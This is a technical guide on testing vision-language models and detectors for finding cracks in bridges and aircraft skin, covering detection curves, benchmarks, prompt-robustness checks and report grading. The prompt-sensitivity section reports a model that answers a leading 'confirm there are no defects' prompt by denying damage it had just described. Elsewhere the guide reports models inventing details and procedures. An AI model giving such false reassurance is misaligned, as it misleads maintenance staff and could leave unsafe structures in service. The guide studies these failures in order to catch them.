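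This matters for the comparison because a VLM doesn't get bored. If the software sends each photograph as a separate request, the answer doesn't depend on how many sound panels came before. A test in which half the photographs show cracks therefore flatters the people. (If the software sends many photographs in one conversation, the earlier answers become part of the input and may influence the later ones.)

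Inspectors also rarely learn what they missed. After a qualification exam, they usually learn only whether they passed, and in service a missed crack may come to light years later, if ever. Virkkunen, Haapalainen and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Feedback and Variation on Inspection Reliability*, tested whether feedback helps, using nine trainees on an advanced inspection course. In each test, the trainees marked cracks in 150 ultrasonic images on a screen. The software showed one group, chosen at random, its hits, misses and false calls after each image, and the other group practised without this feedback.

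Most of the trainees who got feedback improved their a90/95 considerably. One got better at finding small cracks but still missed some large ones, so that trainee's a90/95 barely changed. The study is too small to settle much, with only four trainees in each group after it excluded one who had made 1,290 false calls. Some of the gain may also have come from practice, because the feedback group completed three or four full tests each, while three of the four trainees without feedback completed only one. All the images used signals from the same three cracks, and the study didn't test whether the improvement lasted or extended to other welds.

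Still, the result fits the Purdue finding that years in the job don't help by themselves. Sandia's result is a partial exception, since the three inspectors with the longest careers in aviation were among the best on the aircraft. In a comparison with a model, inspectors who have had an hour of feedback on the test material may do much better than they would on an ordinary working day. A supplier that has tuned its prompt on similar photographs has given the model a comparable advantage.

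### A crack detector against two human curves

In August 2026, Kompanets and colleagues published the most direct attempt at a comparison so far. They ran Faster R-CNN, a conventional object detector rather than a VLM, on 239 photographs of cracks in steel bridges and fitted a POD curve to the hits and misses. The same method would work for a VLM.

The study then compared the model's curve with two curves for human inspectors. One is the Purdue curve. The other is from DNV GL, a company that sets standards for ships and offshore structures, which derived it from data and expert opinion. All three curves can be written as formulas for the log-odds of a hit, using natural logarithms and the crack length *a* in millimetres. Setting the log-odds to 0 gives a50, and setting them to 2.197 gives a90.

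| Curve | Log-odds of a hit | a50 | a90 | POD at 25 mm | POD at 300 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | −1.890 + 0.858·log(a) | 9 mm | 117 mm | 71% | 95% |
| Purdue inspectors | −0.498 + 0.0194·a | 26 mm | 139 mm | 50% | 99.5% |
| DNV GL | 0.954·log(a/37.15) | 37 mm | 372 mm | 41% | 88% |

The detector's curve is above the Purdue curve for cracks up to about 150 mm long and slightly below it for longer ones. It is above the DNV GL curve throughout the range in the table.

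The Purdue curve may be unreliable at both ends. The trial had no crack longer than 137 mm, so the 99.5% at 300 mm is an extrapolation, as Kompanets and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also gives a 38% chance of finding a crack of zero length. The detector's large lead is between these extremes, in the range where the trial did have cracks.

Kompanets and colleagues used the curves to simulate bridges with different mixtures of crack lengths and estimate the total length of cracks each method would miss. In one mixture of mostly short cracks, averaging 37 mm, the detector missed 20% of the total length, against 34% for the Purdue curve and 43% for DNV GL. With cracks averaging 372 mm, the detector missed 3.7%, against 1.7% for Purdue and 9.2% for DNV GL. The simulation is a sensible way to weigh short cracks against long ones, but it leaves out false calls and treats the best-fit curves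 as exact, so it can't correct any bias in them.

### How distance changes the result

Kompanets and colleagues also fitted a version of the curve that includes image resolution, *r*, in pixels per millimetre of steel:

log-odds = −3.446 + 0.881·log(a) + 1.058·log(r)

Doubling the length of a crack multiplies the odds of a hit by about 1.8. Doubling the resolution, which the drone can do by flying at half the distance, multiplies them by about 2.1. Adding resolution as a variable improved the fit far more than chance would explain.

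The table gives the resulting detection sizes and the distance at which a fairly typical drone camera (one pixel covering 0.000125 radians) would reach each resolution. The last column comes from a second analysis, which sorted the images into four resolution bands and fitted a separate curve to each.

| Resolution | Camera distance | a50, single formula | a90, single formula | a90, separate curves |
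|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 pixels/mm | 16 m | 115 mm | 1.4 m | 11.6 m |
| 1.5 pixels/mm | 5.3 m | 31 mm | 372 mm | 274 mm |
| 3 pixels/mm | 2.7 m | 13 mm | 162 mm | 150 mm |
| 17 pixels/mm | 0.5 m | 2 mm | 20 mm | 69 mm |

Kompanets and colleagues conclude that the detector needs more than 3 pixels per millimetre to outperform conventional inspection, which for this camera means flying within about 3 metres. They give 7 metres as the distance for 1.5 pixels per millimetre, but their formula gives 5.3. The two analyses agree well at 3 pixels per millimetre and poorly at the extremes. The top band runs from 4 to 30 pixels per millimetre, so a single curve for it combines very different photographs. An approver shouldn't rely on the 20 mm figure without a trial at that distance.

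To get enough images for the separate curves, the researchers added copies of each photograph shrunk to a half and a quarter of its size. This is a reasonable way to imitate a lower-resolution camera, but the result still rests on only 239 photographs. The detector also resizes every image to 1,500 pixels on its longer side before analysing it, enlarging small images and shrinking large ones. Above that size, a camera with more pixels and the same field of view would score better in the formula, but the detector might receive almost the same picture. Moving the camera closer avoids this problem. An operator using a VLM should measure resolution after the software has resized the image.

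### Problems with the comparison

Inspectors had already found every crack in the 239 photographs, so on this set people scored 100% and the detector about 90%. The Purdue curve also includes cracks that people missed. Suppose a bridge has 100 cracks 25 mm long. Inspectors would find 50 of them, according to the Purdue curve, and the detector would find 71% of those 50, or about 35. To equal the inspectors, it would also have to find about 15 of the 50 they missed. It may well do so, but the photographs provide no evidence either way. Kompanets and colleagues explain that the images come from routine inspections, but don't discuss this bias.

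The inspectors' length marks also appear in the photographs given to the detector, and in some photographs the inspector had scraped off paint at the tips of the crack, making the crack easier to see. The training images include similar marks, so the network may have learned to associate chalk lines and bare metal with cracks. Kompanets and colleagues describe the marks but do not report testing their effect.

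The human and machine trials used different cracks, on different steel, in different light. The Purdue inspectors worked at arm's length on a clean test frame, while the detector's photographs were taken 0.5 to 5 metres from dirty bridges. These differences could favour either the inspectors or the detector. Kompanets and colleagues account for some of them by modelling resolution, and note that neither human curve includes it. They don't test people and the detector on the same set of cracks.

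Two smaller features of the test could also raise the detector's score. The 239 test photographs were kept out of training, but the rest were assigned at random, so the training set could include other photographs of the same bridge or the same crack. A detection also counts as a hit if its box covers at least 80% of the true one, however large the box is. This rule was adopted because the usual measure of overlap is too strict for long, thin cracks, but it gives full credit to a box much larger than the crack, and an inspector who reported "a crack somewhere on this girder" would deserve less.

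The detector's false calls are hard to compare with the inspectors'. The detector made false calls on 20% of images, at a threshold set low to avoid misses. Every test photograph contains a crack, so the detector's rate on photographs of sound steel is unknown. The Purdue inspectors averaged 90 false calls on 147 specimens, but specimens and photographs are different units, so this is not necessarily a worse result.

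The study still improves on comparing a detector's benchmark score with an inspector's reputation. It shows that the detector finds most of the cracks that people have found and that distance matters a great deal. Testing the claim that the detector outperforms people on cracks shorter than 150 mm requires a trial in which both could miss the same crack.

### Running a fair comparison

A fair trial can use the test set from the sample plan, as long as nobody has inspected or marked the panels before the drone photographs them. It also needs to compare the model with both inspectors on a lift and people who read drone photographs at a desk, because replacing one is a different proposal from replacing the other.

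| Group | What they inspect | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on a lift | The panels themselves | Current practice |
| Inspectors at a screen | The drone photographs | Against the lift group, what is lost by working from photographs |
| The model | The same photographs | Against the screen group, how well the model reads them |

If the model does worse than the inspectors on the lift but as well as those viewing the images on a screen, a better prompt may not help much and the operator should fly closer. Without the inspectors at the screen, the operator couldn't tell whether the images or the model caused the gap.

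Each human group should have at least ten inspectors, the minimum in NASA's newer method, drawn at random from those who do the job because volunteers may be unusually keen. The inspectors should use their normal tools, take their normal time and get no feedback during the trial. They must be instructed to report every crack, even on a part that is obviously scrap. Otherwise, the model will get credit for cracks that an inspector saw but didn't record. The same scoring rule should apply to the model and the inspectors, including for cracks reported as "possible".

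Prevalence, the share of photographs that show a crack, is the hardest condition to get right. Ten people reading all 1,320 photographs in the sample plan, at a minute each, would need 220 hours in total. Removing most of the photographs without cracks would save time but make cracks unrealistically common, which would help the inspectors but not the model. Where inspectors already read photographs as part of their job, the operator can follow the breast-screening study and mix the test photographs into their ordinary work over several months. Someone must then remove the reports on the test photographs before they trigger a repair.

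Because the model and the inspectors examine the same cracks, the analysis should compare their results crack by crack. Suppose an inspector finds 78 of 120 cracks and the model finds 84. If the model found 18 that the inspector missed, and the inspector found 12 that the model missed, the model's lead could easily be luck, since a split at least that uneven happens about 36% of the time when the two are equally good. If the model found everything the inspector did and six more, the totals would be the same, but the corresponding figure would be about 3%. The list of disagreements is also worth reading, particularly if the 12 cracks that only the inspector found include the longest ones.

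The tester should repeat this for each inspector and report how many of them the model beats and at what rate of false calls. Comparing the model only with the average is too lenient when inspectors vary as much as they did at Purdue. A system that found 50 of the 70 cracks there would have beaten the average but missed ten more than the best inspector. A model that beats human inspectors can also still fail the requirement. One with an a90 of 4 inches would have done better than the pooled Purdue inspectors, but the aircraft skin in the sample requirement fails when a crack reaches 4 inches.

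## Testing for failures specific to vision-language models

A trial on known cracks shows how many a model finds, but not why it misses the rest. A VLM can also fail in ways that would be strange in a human inspector. It may change its answer because the question was reworded, or give the same answer when shown a different photograph. Researchers have found both problems on industrial images, mostly photographs of manufactured products, and mostly with models that have since been replaced.

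An inspector can repeat most of these tests on the model under consideration, using the 30 photographs of cracks and 140 of sound skin in the development portion of the sample plan.

### What the MMAD benchmark measures

Many published scores come from MMAD, a 2025 benchmark with 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 photographs of products such as screws, cables and supermarket goods. The questions cover seven tasks. In one, the model judges whether the product has an anomaly, meaning a departure from its normal appearance. Four concern the defect (its type, location, description and analysis), and two concern the product. The model usually also receives a photograph of a defect-free product for comparison.

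In March 2026, *AD-Copilot* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model trained for industrial inspection and reported that it averaged 82.3%, compared with 78.7% for ordinary people and 86.7% for experts. By September, a model called Anomaly-LR had scored higher than the experts (Yeh, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *Industrial Anomaly Detection via Defect-Grounded Reasoning in Visual Latent Space*). *Inspect Before You Decide* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also tested general models, including GPT-5.5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the seven tasks and the average over all seven.

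| Task | Experts | Ordinary people | AD-Copilot | Anomaly-LR | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an anomaly? | 95.2 | 86.9 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 70.0 |
| Defect type | 75.0 | 66.3 | 74.3 | 82.7 | 64.9 |
| Defect location | 92.3 | 85.6 | 76.4 | 81.6 | 62.3 |
| Defect description | 83.3 | 71.3 | 84.9 | 89.3 | 76.0 |
| Average of all seven | 86.7 | 78.7 | 82.3 | 87.1 | 75.8 |

The task in the top row, deciding whether there is an anomaly, is the closest to an inspector's main job, and all three models do worse on it than ordinary people. This is hard to see in the average because each task counts for only a seventh of it. Anomaly-LR could guess at random on this task and still average 83.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, had the highest score on the task in Chen and colleagues' comparison, at 83.4%, although its overall average is well below Anomaly-LR's.

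Training a model to describe defects can make it worse at finding them. According to *InspectorGPT* (2026), the specialised model JUDO scores 20 points higher than the general model it came from at describing defects, but 6 points lower at detecting whether a defect is present.

Some of the high scores also reflect training on the benchmark's own photographs. Yeh and colleagues trained Anomaly-LR on 1,600 MMAD photographs covering all 38 product categories, then tested it on the rest of the photographs. Fairly ordinary training on those 1,600 raised the base model from 71.1% to 87.0%, and the new reasoning method added only 0.1 points. Jiang and colleagues kept MMAD's product categories out of their training data, so AD-Copilot's lower average is probably a better guide to how such a model would perform on an unfamiliar product.

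The multiple-choice format also helps models, because the listed answers suggest what to look for. In *RobustMAD*, Arunan, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models both multiple-choice and open questions about 410 photographs. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open-weight model, chose the right option 97.6% of the time on basic questions, such as an object's name or material. Its open answers to such questions averaged less than 4 out of 5. GPT-5 graded the open answers and agreed with human judges on 93.8% of a sample. The two scales differ, so the size of the drop means little, but open questions are closer to the task of drafting inspection reports, where the model has no options to choose from.

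### Small flaws in large photographs

The clearest evidence on small cracks comes from *InspectVLM* (Wallace, Corley and Lwowski, 2025), by researchers at the inspection company Zeitview. They trained Florence-2, a small VLM, on 292,341 drone images of wind turbines, solar farms and roofs. The model identified 89.5% of the images that showed an anomaly, against 59.3% for a conventional classifier. It did worse when it had to draw boxes around cracks on turbines. It found only 19.8% of the cracks, and only one in six of its boxes was right. Faster R-CNN, the type of detector used in the steel-bridge study, found 43.7% of the cracks.

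Wallace and colleagues suspect that the model's visual features are too coarse for barely visible cracks and that, unlike the detector, it can't process an image at several scales. They didn't test these explanations separately. Shrinking the crack images probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the software reduced them only from 1,024 to 768 pixels a side.

Whole drone photographs lose much more detail. MMAD's standard settings allow at most 1,280 visual tokens per image, or about a million pixels at 28 by 28 pixels per token. The 15.7-million-pixel turbine photographs mentioned earlier would therefore shrink to about a quarter of their width and height. In *GenAU*, Zhou, Rehm and colleagues (2026) build on a model that combines a small view of the whole image with up to 36 tiles of 384 by 384 pixels. They found the whole-image view too coarse for outlining defects, so they had to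 reassemble the tiles.

Close-ups help models find some of the flaws they miss. In Chen and colleagues' system, EVAD, a model looks at the whole photograph, picks regions to enlarge and then reconsiders its answer. On one of MMAD's four image collections, this corrected 38 misses and 17 false calls but created 5 misses and 9 false calls. On another collection, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 80.8%.

Like repeated runs, close-ups give a model more chances to raise a false alarm. If a model checked 16 close-ups cropped from each photograph, with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm on each, it would raise at least one false alarm on 28% of photographs of sound products. EVAD limits this problem by checking each close-up against the whole photograph and a picture of a sound product.

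To test for lost detail, an inspector can take photographs of 15 cracks, including some that the model misses, and copy each photograph at a half, a quarter and an eighth of its resolution. They should also crop a close-up of each crack at full resolution. If the model finds a crack in the close-up but not in the full photograph, the operator should split the photograph into tiles or fly closer. If it misses the crack in both, more pixels may not help. The pilot should repeat a few photographs from different distances, because a shrunken copy doesn't reproduce camera shake or poor focus. When Arunan and colleagues blurred half of their photographs and darkened the rest, MiniCPM-V 4.5's score on questions about anomalies in single photographs dropped from 82.9% to 77.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash's barely changed.

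### Right defect, wrong place

Under the sample requirement, a detection counts only if the model identifies the right rivet. MMAD tests location with multiple-choice phrases, and AD-Copilot picks the right one 76% of the time. Jiang and colleagues also asked it to draw a box around the defect, then measured intersection over union, the area shared by the box and the true region divided by the total area they cover. Only 21% of its answers reached 0.5, and only 55% reached 0.1.

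A Karlsruhe study of used gear wheels found a similar weakness in GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task. In *Autonomously Detecting Defects in Circular Production Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Koch, Ohland and colleagues report that the defect positions it gave were off by 189 pixels on average with the best of several prompts. The model often detected the defect itself, and a separate experiment with red dots led them to attribute the errors to a general difficulty with positions.

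Part of the cause is the weak link between the model's words and regions of the image. According to Jiang and colleagues, VLMs usually encode each photograph separately and compare them only afterwards, in terms close to language. This process preserves information about a hole, because it has an obvious name, but may lose a faint scratch. They added a component that compares the two images directly and passes 100 extra tokens to the language model, which raised AD-Copilot's MMAD average from 80.5% to 82.3%. Better training data had already added about 8 points, so the missing comparison is probably only part of the problem.

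Regular patterns can hide a model's weakness at locating objects. InspectVLM located 92% of components in regular solar arrays, about the same as a conventional model. On roofs, where vents and other fixtures have no fixed arrangement, it located 49%, against 74% for the conventional model. Wallace and colleagues noticed that it could fill in components along a regular pattern even where shadow or another object partly hid them. This helps when counting solar panels, but a model that does this might report a missing rivet as present.

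One simple test is to give the model a mirrored copy of a photograph. If the original shows a row of 12 rivets with a crack at the third from the left, the draft for the mirrored copy should place the crack at the tenth from the left. The inspector should also photograph a panel with one rivet removed and check whether the draft mentions the gap.

### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

Before changing the prompt, the inspector should run the same prompt twice on all 170 development photographs. If 10 verdicts change between the two runs, 12 changes after rewording the prompt are no evidence that the wording matters. Many published studies suppress this variation, so they are little help in predicting it. Koch and colleagues set GPT-4o to choose the most probable token as far as possible, and Arunan and colleagues did the same for multiple-choice questions. A service running on the supplier's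 default settings may vary more.

The most worrying example of sensitivity to wording comes from RobustMAD, published in July 2026, in which Qwen3-VL-4B was shown a photograph of a damaged cable. When asked whether the object had any defects, the model correctly reported exposed, frayed copper wires. When the prompt was "Confirm that there are no major defects in the object shown", it answered that there were none and described the insulation as intact. A VLM generates text that is likely to follow the text and image it receives, and a confirmation is a likely reply to a request for one. Arunan and colleagues present this as an illustration and don't report how often it happens, so an operator needs to measure the rate for its own model.

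Nobody at a well-run site would deliberately prompt a model this way, and a frozen prompt prevents technicians from doing it by accident. But software may add text from the maintenance record to the prompt, and an entry such as "panel repaired and passed in March" could have much the same effect.

Even helpful text can change the balance between missed defects and false alarms. In *Automating Industrial Quality Assurance*, a second Karlsruhe study, Liu, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave photographs of starter motors to the model Pixtral. With the photographs alone, it found 90% of the defective motors. When the prompt also included technical documents, it found only 43%, but 97% of the motors it rejected were now truly defective. Liu and colleagues think the documents' strict criteria led the model to pass borderline cases. Lowering the confidence needed to reject a motor raised detection to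 81%. However, they chose that threshold using the test images, which they acknowledge a real site couldn't do. The original labels were also subjective, so some of the "missed" motors may have been acceptable.

Examples can have a similar effect. The gear-wheel study used 408 photographs of 15 wheels, half of them showing damage that the researchers had made by hand. The percentages they report correspond roughly to these counts:

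| Prompt for GPT-4o | Misses on 204 damaged images | False calls on 204 sound images |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 1 | 64 |
| Instructions and four fixed examples | 20 | 0 |
| Instructions and the four most similar images | 2 | 16 |

Accuracy rose from 84% to 95% with the fixed examples, but misses rose from 1 to 20. The third prompt was almost as accurate as the second and had far fewer misses, so it might suit a safety inspection better. The examples also influenced which defects the model named. When all four examples showed broken teeth, the model reported broken teeth in 196 photographs, although only 108 had them, and dirt in 36, although 108 had it.

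At the other extreme, the prompt may have almost no effect. In *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection*, Samele, Lomurno and colleagues (June 2026) tested three specialised detectors that take text as well as images. For one of them, AnomalyGPT, AUROC stayed at 0.974 when they removed the list of possible defects from the prompt, and then the description of a normal product. It fell to 0.826 only when they also removed the name of the object. This insensitivity to the prompt is a problem when the detector is asked to do something specific. When the prompt told it to inspect a single component, and defects elsewhere counted as normal, AUROC fell from 0.903 to 0.663 because the detector still responded to the other defects.

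The other two detectors also did much worse on that task. Samele and colleagues modified one of them, LogSAD, to analyse only the region that matched the named component. The drop caused by irrelevant defects shrank from 0.246 to 0.085, which they interpret as restored instruction-following. But the modified detector started from a lower score, and after the drop it scored 0.651, below the original's 0.730. The modification helped only when the prompt named three components.

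The three detectors scored 0.712, 0.505 and 0.315 on photographs of real electrical panels when each prompt named one type of defect. Random guessing would score 0.5. Samele and colleagues left out general VLMs because those don't produce the maps of suspicious regions that the benchmark needs. Their findings are therefore a reason to test whether a general model ignores instructions, but not evidence that it does.

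The prompts below test for all of these problems. The inspector should run each of them on the same cracked and sound photographs.

| Prompt | What should happen |
|---|---|
| "List every cracked rivet in this photograph" | This is the baseline |
| "Which of these rivets, if any, have cracks?" | Same rivets as the baseline |
| "Confirm that this panel has no cracks" | Same rivets as the baseline |
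| "Describe the crack in this panel" | Same rivets, and no crack on a sound panel |
| "Check only the six rivets on the left" | No report of a crack on the right |
| The baseline plus "This panel passed its last inspection" | Same rivets as the baseline |

Testing a model on 30 cracks is enough to find a common problem, but it can miss a rare one. If a leading prompt changes none of 30 correct reports, the true rate at which it changes correct reports could still be almost 10%.

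### Answers that don't depend on the photograph

During training, InspectVLM at first answered yes to only 20–30% of questions about whether an image showed an anomaly. From the fourth pass through the training data onwards, it answered yes to every one. Wallace and colleagues blame fixed prompts, a choice of only two answers, an uneven mix of the two and repetitive examples. Under those conditions, a model can reduce its training error by learning the usual answer instead of examining the image. (A model that always answers yes finds 100% of anomalies, so the 89.5% quoted above must come from an earlier stage or a separate run.)

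Such a collapse is easy to catch if the test includes plenty of photographs of defect-free items. Milder versions are harder to notice because the answers still vary. Qwen3-VL-4B described a nut with four prongs as a hexagonal flange nut, and InternVL3.5-4B described a grid of diamonds as hexagonal. Arunan and colleagues think expectations learned from text overrode the details of the image. When questions contained false assumptions, other models invented a voltage rating for a medicine capsule and a diameter for a bottle cap that wasn't there. Most of the small models scored under 65% on multiple-choice questions of this kind, while GPT-5 Nano scored 76% and Gemini 3 Flash 97%.

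An inspector can test whether a model reports findings that the image doesn't support by sending it a plain grey image with the usual prompt. The correct answer is "cannot judge". A report of a crack is obviously wrong, but "no cracks visible" is more dangerous, because in service that answer would clear a part when the camera had failed.

The inspector can also keep the text the same, including the aircraft's number and the panel's history, and swap in a photograph with a crack at a different rivet. The draft should report the crack where the new photograph shows it. In a third test, the inspector asks about a crack that doesn't exist, such as "How long is the crack at rivet 7?" when rivet 7 is sound. Twenty photographs of each kind would take little time to prepare, and a model that fails on several of them isn't ready for a full trial.

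### The newest models, and sound parts that look wrong

Published tests lag behind the models. The newest commercial model in Chen and colleagues' comparison, which appeared in November 2026, was GPT-5.5. There appears to be no published trial of the frontier models of late 2026 on industrial flaws of known size. The nearest evidence is *RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 26 models in October, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 1,378 computer-generated photographs of solar installation and vehicle repair. The questions about these photographs have exact answers. On three questions that the researchers also tested with real photographs, the models ranked in a similar order for both kinds of photograph.

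The models read labels and number plates very well. Judging small parts and physical relationships was much harder:

| Question | Average model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the bolt present? | 67% | 82% |
| Is the damage minor, moderate or severe? | 61% | 75% |
| Does the wire touch the roof? | 57% | 74% |
| Does the tape measure lean? | 55% | 82% |
| What does the tape read, to within 1/8 inch? | 11% | 36% |

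The last row matters for the sample requirement because the draft states each crack's length. A model that can't read a tape measure accurately may also estimate crack length poorly from the photograph.

The tape measures also show how sound items can cause false calls. On average, the models described 75% of upright tapes as leaning. They did so more often when the photographer had tilted the camera, and in close shots with little of the roof in view. The models seem to have judged the tape's angle against the edge of the picture instead of against the solar panel. In the photographs that failed the benchmark's quality rules, most tapes did lean, so the same tendency produced better scores. A test with too few upright tapes would have hidden the problem.

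Perrault and colleagues checked whether the models had rejected a photograph first and then invented a defect to justify the verdict. They reran nine models on 150 photographs, asking for the verdict last or not at all. For seven models, the number of reported defects changed no more than it would between ordinary runs. The other two, the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemma 4 31B, reported fewer defects when they didn't have to give a verdict first. An operator using a small model should therefore try asking for the observations before the verdict.

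The models followed their instructions fairly consistently. When they reported a defect that the instructions did not allow, they rejected the photograph at least 89% of the time. Most of their wrong rejections came from misreading the scene. This is a different failure from the one Samele and colleagues found, and clearer instructions are less likely to fix it. A majority vote of all 26 models did no better than the best single model, so the models must often have made the same mistakes.

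For the aircraft skin, the inspector can start with the 40 development photographs of sound panels that look cracked, and add photographs of sound panels that look unusual in other ways. These might include a repair patch, mismatched paint, a replacement rivet of another type, or an ordinary panel that the pilot photographed with the camera tilted 20 degrees. The inspector should record the model's description of each photograph. If the model repeatedly describes the edge of a repair patch as a crack, the operator can estimate the extra work from the number of patches in the fleet. If the camera angle causes the errors, the pilot can often correct it.

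### Why a benchmark score can't become a POD curve

A model's MMAD score, which a supplier may offer as evidence that the model can find cracks, is not enough to work out its POD curve. The curve needs a size and a hit or miss for every flaw, but the score combines flaws of all sizes. The model in the earlier worked example had a POD of 14% at 0.2 inch, 52% at 0.4 inch, 93% at 1.0 inch and 96% at 1.2 inches. It would find 33% of the cracks on a test made up equally of the two shorter lengths, and about 95% on a test made up equally of the two longer ones. The score depends on the crack lengths in the test, even though the model and its POD curve stay the same.

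Like any single accuracy figure, the score also doesn't separate misses from false calls. MMAD's 39,672 questions amount to fewer independent trials, because there are nearly five for each photograph, and many don't test detection.

Measured accuracy also depends on the choice of products. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that Chen and colleagues used in EVAD, started with 86.9% accuracy at judging whether an image showed an anomaly in one of MMAD's collections and 60.3% on the supermarket goods. Its overall figure of 73.1% is the average over four collections.

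The image collections behind MMAD mark where the defects are, so a researcher with the model's individual answers could measure each defect in pixels and plot detection against size. This curve would be more useful for comparing models than a single average. Converting pixels to millimetres would require the scale of every photograph, and the curve would still describe defects in screws and cables, not cracks in aircraft skin.

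## Grading the written report

A detection trial checks only whether each draft reports a crack at the right rivet, but maintenance staff may act on everything else in the draft. A draft that names the right rivet counts as a hit even if it gives the wrong crack length, and that error can keep an unsafe aircraft flying.

### A sample report, claim by claim

Suppose a model drafts this report from a drone photograph of 12 rivets:

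> Crack at rivet 7, about 0.5 inch long. Minor damage, probably from a hard landing. Re-inspect in 5,000 flight hours under procedure SK-417. No other cracks found.

An engineer then examines the panel and finds that the crack at rivet 7 is 2 inches long. A 0.5-inch crack at rivet 11 is also visible in the photograph. At the growth rate in the sample requirement, a 0.5-inch crack would reach 1 inch by the next inspection, and a 2-inch crack would reach 4 inches, the length at which the skin fails.

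To grade the draft, the engineer splits it into report claims, each of which is one checkable statement.

| Claim | Draft | What the engineer found | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Damage on this panel | Damage on this panel | Correct |
| Type | Crack | Crack | Correct |
| Location | Rivet 7 | Rivet 7 | Correct |
| Size | 0.5 inch | 2 inches | Wrong |
| Severity | Minor | Needs repair before flight | Wrong |
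| Cause | Hard landing | Nothing in the photograph shows the cause | Unsupported |
| Recommended action | Re-inspect in 5,000 flight hours | Repair now | Wrong |
| Procedure | SK-417 | No such procedure exists | Wrong |
| Second crack | None reported | 0.5-inch crack at rivet 11 | Missing |

A claim is "unsupported" if the evidence given to the model can't establish it. The aircraft may have had a hard landing, but a model that guesses causes will often be wrong.

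Most of the research on this kind of grading comes from radiology, where AI models also draft reports from images. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes software that splits a draft and a radiologist's report into single findings, matches the ones about the same thing and grades each match. Two of its rules are useful for inspection. The first is that "pulmonary edema" in one report and "no pulmonary edema" in the other count as a single error, not an omission plus an invention. In the sample, "no other cracks found" and the missing crack at rivet 11 are likewise one error. The second is that radiologists can skip most normal findings, but omitting "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error if the doctor ordered the scan to look for one. A draft that skips rivet 9 is therefore at fault if the requirement is to check every rivet.

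The wrong length leads to both the wrong severity and the wrong action. Counting all three errors shows an engineer what would go wrong in the hangar, but it counts one misreading three times. Comparisons between models are fairer if they also report the number of badly described flaws.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

Three of the nine claims in the sample are correct, but that fraction treats a wrong length and a wrong cause as equally serious. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, offer a scoring formula for chest X-ray reports that takes account of consequences. Each real finding has a weight *w*: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it needs action but isn't urgent, 0.25 if it is only worth recording, and 0 if it is expected and harmless. Each significant error in describing a finding adds 0.5 to a penalty *E*. A finding that appears in the draft then earns

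credit = *w* × *w*/(*w* + *E*)

The score is the total credit, minus the weights of any invented findings, divided by the total weight of the real findings.

The original formula covers only findings and their descriptions, but an operator could extend it to actions and procedures. In the sample, the crack at rivet 7 is urgent (*w* = 1) and the one at rivet 11 is not (*w* = 0.5). The draft has five errors about rivet 7: size, severity, cause, action and procedure. The cause counts as significant because blaming the crack on a hard landing could stop engineers from checking the same rivet on other aircraft. *E* is therefore 2.5, which makes the credit 1/3.5 ≈ 0.29 and the score 0.29/1.5 ≈ 0.19.

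A perfect report scores 1, and a blank form stating "no damage" scores 0. If the draft had also invented an urgent crack at rivet 3, it would score −0.42. (The formula compresses negative results so that they never go below −1.) Negative scores make sense in radiology, because a doctor may spend longer correcting a bad draft than filling in a normal template. They suit aircraft less well, because an invented crack takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while a missed one can destroy the aircraft. An operator should therefore give invented findings a smaller weight.

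An average score is not safe to use alone, however it is weighted, because good drafts can outweigh a dangerous one. The operator also needs a rule that fails any draft whose advice would let a crack reach critical size before the next inspection. The sample draft fails under this rule regardless of its score.

People find it hard to agree on which errors matter. When pairs of radiologists marked the errors in 300 CT reports for Corbière and colleagues, their agreement was 0.69 on the number of errors but only 0.40 on the number of significant ones, on a scale where 1 means they ranked the reports identically and 0 means no relationship. Written tolerances help. For example, Baharoon and colleagues treat a measurement error on a small lung nodule as significant if it exceeds 2 mm. For cracks, an operator can calculate the tolerance from the growth rate and the inspection interval.

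### Three systems that write reports

Three papers from April and May 2026 describe systems that write inspection reports.

Malikussaid and Gohar, whose turbine-blade system passes a detector's results to a small language model, note that general models write fluent reports with incorrect maintenance codes, wrong urgency and references to procedures that don't exist. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority*, Yasuno (2026) trained a VLM on Japanese bridge inspections and added an automatic quality check and a repair-priority score. In *SemiFA*, Kaushik (2026) built a chain of AI agents that describe a fault on a semiconductor wafer, suggest its cause, rate its severity and recommend changes to the manufacturing process.

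| System | Test data | Main results | Who judged the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malikussaid and Gohar | 70 blade photographs with 187 marked regions | 4% of content incorrect; score of 8.6 out of 10; 89% of recommendations traceable to a procedure | GPT-4o gave the score; a domain expert checked traceability |
| Yasuno | 800 bridge photographs with inspectors' notes | Average text similarity of 0.69, where 1 is identical | Software compared the text with the notes; a language model checked its quality |
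| Kaushik | 140 wafer maps for naming the fault; 5 cases for the suggested cause | 92.1% of faults named correctly; score of 3.6 out of 5 for the cause | GPT-4o |

The turbine-blade results look the strongest. GPT-4V, working directly from the photographs, scored 3.3 out of 10, and 65% of its content was incorrect. But GPT-4o graded the reports' factual accuracy against the detector's output, not the true flaws. The detector found 87.5% of the annotated regions, averaged over the four classes. If it missed a region, a report that also left it out could still get full marks. More than half of the annotated regions were dirt or markings, so fewer than half showed real damage.

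Malikussaid and Gohar suggest that a 4% error rate brings the system closer to use without mandatory expert review. That seems premature, because the 4% could include the errors that matter most, a wrong length or a wrong urgency.

Yasuno's system shows that a respectable average can hide a complete failure. Of the 800 reports, 727 passed the quality check. Whatever the photograph showed, all 727 named the main girder, 724 mentioned exposed reinforcing bars and 717 mentioned spalling, where concrete breaks away. The priority rules, which any engineer could audit, weighted severity at 40% and damage type at 35%, but they gave all 727 reports the same score, 0.54, and the same middle priority. Yasuno reports this and acknowledges that text similarity doesn't test whether individual details are right.

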